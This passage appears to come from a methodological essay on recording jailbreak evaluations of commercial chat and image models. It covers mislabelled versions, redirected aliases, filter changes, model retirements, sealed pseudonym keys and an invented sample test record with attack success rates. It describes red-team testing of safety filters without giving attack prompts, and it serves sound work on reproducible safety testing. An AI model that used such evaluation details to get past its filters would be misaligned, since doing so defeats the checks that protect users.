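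The Google labels have similar problems. "Gemini 1.5" is incomplete because Google offered both Pro and Flash versions. The first Gemini model with image output in Google's release notes is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, so a separate image model probably made these pictures too.

In *Beyond Visual Safety*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They date the GPT-5 release to January 12, 2026 and the Gemini release to January 15. Neither release appears in the providers' API records.

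Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and shut it down in the Gemini API on September 29, 2025. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists September 24, 2025 as the retirement date for the last version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on Google Cloud. Google's notes for January 15, 2026 list only retirements of other models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry for January 12. By then, GPT-5 had been available to developers since August 2025, and OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

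The preprint is dated January 23, so the "release" dates are probably the days the team ran its tests. That would make sense for GPT-5, which was still available, although the label would still omit the image model. It doesn't explain Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google could have redirected the old name to a newer model, but its notes mention no redirect, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* describes a shut-down model as "completely turned off". The API records don't cover the Gemini app, but an app test in January 2026 would almost certainly have reached a newer model.

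The result therefore probably comes from a later Gemini system that readers can't identify. Anyone who trusts the label would treat the result as evidence about a 2024 model, and might assume that Google had since fixed the problem.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They found that the March and June versions of GPT-4 answered many of the same questions differently, including sensitive ones. They could compare the versions because OpenAI had kept both snapshots available.

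According to OpenAI's own records, the company introduced the alias chat-latest on May 5, 2026 and had redirected it five times by November 24. In May and June it pointed to ChatGPT's "Instant" model, but since August it has pointed to the latest model available to paying subscribers.

A change like this can look like a difference between tasks. Suppose a team sends chat-latest written questions in the first week of October and questions about images in the second. OpenAI moved the alias on October 7, so a gap between the two tasks could come from the new model. Sending the requests in random order would spread the change over both tasks, but the overall rate would still blend the two versions' rates and match neither. If 60% of the requests reached a version with a 10% jailbreak rate and 40% reached one with a 30% rate, the study would report 18%.

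A model's behavior can change even under a fixed name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later corrected a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fault could have raised jailbreak rates if the models missed the harm in a picture, or lowered them if the models failed to follow the harmful instruction. OpenAI had corrected a smaller image fault in GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after release, and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

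Default settings change as well. According to xAI's *Release Notes* for August, the default quality for grok-imagine-image-2.0 changed from medium for all requests to low for new pictures and medium for edits. Defaults also differ between versions of a chat model. GPT-5 used a medium level of reasoning by default, while GPT-5.1 used none. Reasoning made a large difference to one Grok model's results in Cisco's tests, so "default settings" is too vague for a record.

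Anthropic doesn't change a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) under an existing identifier, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. The differences may well be minor for ordinary users, but they could be large for a jailbreak rate. In FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5, filters did all the blocking of plain requests, so a change to those filters could greatly change the result even if the model stayed the same. A record therefore needs a test date even when it names a snapshot.

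Testers can look for such changes by sending the same small set of prompts at the start and end of a study. Small sets only reveal large changes. With *n* prompts in each run and a true rate of about 20%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / *n*)

if the two runs count as separate samples. That is 5.7 points for 100 prompts, so a change of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points.

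Testers also now have less control over how random a model's answers are. Many older studies controlled this with a setting called "temperature", but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated October 21. A team repeating an older study on these models can't copy its temperature and may need several responses per goal to get a steady jailbreak rate.

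### How long a result can be repeated

Many of the models behind the published comparisons are already hard to reach, or soon will be:

| Model | Tested by | Access through the provider's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ma and colleagues | Requests go to Gemini 3.1 Pro since March 9, 2026 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Ma and colleagues, Cisco | Requests go to Grok 4.3 since May 15, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Lee and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Only for past users since September 18, 2026 |
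| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Appen | Retirement date of November 30, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Lee and colleagues, Appen | Shutdown date of December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Appen, Peng and colleagues | Shutdown date of January 14, 2027 |

Rerunning Ma and colleagues' tests today under the original model names would produce results for newer versions of Gemini and Grok. A team can repeat a Gemini 2.5 result only if it has used those models before.

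Companies also retire the models used as judges. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 nano, one of Lee and colleagues' three judges, on December 11. After that date, researchers won't be able to score a new product with the same three judges through the standard APIs. Another of the judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is an open model, so researchers can keep their own copy.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models but only three for image models, so a product's image model can be retired before the chat model tested with it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It is preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that Anthropic has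 retired may still be running there, which is one reason to record the platform as well as the model.

Although testers can't preserve a commercial model, they can save the exact prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts, restricting access to harmful material. A later team could then rescore the old responses with a new judge, even if it couldn't generate new responses.

### Pseudonyms and sealed keys

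Some testers replace product names with letters, as GAO did in its public summary. Hiding names can make ratings fairer, because raters who know which company produced an answer may judge it more kindly or more harshly. It also avoids showing attackers which product is easiest to exploit for each task.

But letters are useful only if they keep the same meaning. Take the average UniSAFE rates for GPT-5 (8.1% on text output, 30.4% on images) and Gemini-2.5 (33.0% and 48.3%). Suppose the researchers had called GPT-5 "Model A" in the text table and "Model B" in the image table. Anyone who joined the tables would see this:

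| Label | Text output | Image output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.1% | 48.3% | 28.2% |
| Model B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 31.7% |

GPT-5 had the lower jailbreak rate on both text and images, with an average of about 19% against 41% for the other model. If each row combined results from two different products, one model would seem much safer with text and the other much safer with images, and their averages would be close. Standardising the task mix would not fix this, because each row would still combine two products.

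Changing the letters between releases of a dataset causes similar problems. A correction to "Model B's image results" is useless if that letter refers to another product in the next release. No one can repeat a test, either, without knowing which product the letter stands for.

A fixed pseudonym with a sealed key avoids these problems and keeps the names hidden during rating. The researchers give each configuration a random code, use that code in every table and release, and never assign it to another configuration. If the provider updates the model, the new version gets a new code. A separate file, the key, links each code to a full record of what the researchers tested.

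Before rating starts, the researchers publish a cryptographic hash of the key file, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing the file would change the hash, so readers can later check that nobody swapped the names after seeing the results. The file should also contain a long random string. Without it, anyone who could guess the file's format could calculate a hash for each of the 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ways to assign four letters to the four known products and find the one that matches the published hash.

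The raters learn the model names once they have finished. The provider should learn straight away, because it may be able to fix the fault, as OpenAI tried to do after Mindgard's finding. An independent reviewer can hold a copy of the key to the names, and the public can see it on a date announced in advance, such as 90 days after the provider received the results.

Raters may still recognise an anonymised product from a stock refusal or a watermark. Withholding the names also gives limited protection against attackers, who can try all four products themselves. Permanent anonymity is therefore hard to justify, especially as buyers and regulators can't act on a jailbreak rate without knowing which product it belongs to.

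### A record for one result

The following record is for an invented image-editing test, with a second column for the same test in the ChatGPT app:

| Item | Test through the API | Test in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and route | OpenAI, Responses API | OpenAI, ChatGPT website, Plus plan, UK account |
| Chat model | gpt-6-astra, both requested and returned | Name shown in the menu; exact version not disclosed |
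| Image model | gpt-image-2.5-sunburst | Not disclosed |
| Settings | Medium reasoning, high image quality, default moderation, no developer instructions | Memory off, new chat for each attempt; other settings not disclosed |
| System prompt and filter versions | No system prompt set by tester; filter versions not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Date and time | December 2, 2026, 14:05–16:40 UTC | December 3, 2026, 09:10–17:30 UTC |
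| Task | Image editing, 100 harmful goals | Same |
| Attempts | 5 per goal, 500 in total | Same |
| Judge | claude-sonnet-4-6, scoring instructions version 3, checked against 200 human labels | Same |

The outcomes of the 500 API attempts need a table of their own, because a single success rate would hide where the others failed:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Filter blocked the request before the chat model replied | 120 |
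| Chat model refused in words | 90 |
| Chat model gave a harmless text answer but made no picture | 20 |
| Filter blocked the finished picture | 60 |
| User received a picture that the judge rated harmless | 150 |
| User received a picture that the judge rated prohibited | 50 |
| Request timed out, including on three retries | 10 |

With the ten time-outs excluded, the attack success rate is 50 / 490, or 10.2% of attempts. Refusals and blocks total 270 / 490, or 55.1%. If the 50 prohibited pictures came from 22 of the goals, the attack succeeded at least once on 22% of goals. In the app, a tester may not be able to tell a filter's block from the chat model's refusal. The accurate entry is then a combined row labelled "refused or blocked, stage not visible".

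An empty cell is ambiguous, so the tester should say why an item is missing. "Not disclosed" means that the tester looked and the provider doesn't publish it, and the entry should give the page checked and the date. "Not recorded" means that the tester could have noted the item but didn't. "Not applicable" means that the test didn't involve the item, such as the image model in a text-only test. A guess can still be useful if the tester gives the reason for it, as in "probably DALL·E 3, ChatGPT's image model at the time". Asking the chatbot which version it is isn't reliable, because models often get this wrong. If the provider later discloses the item, the tester can add it with the date and leave the original entry in place.
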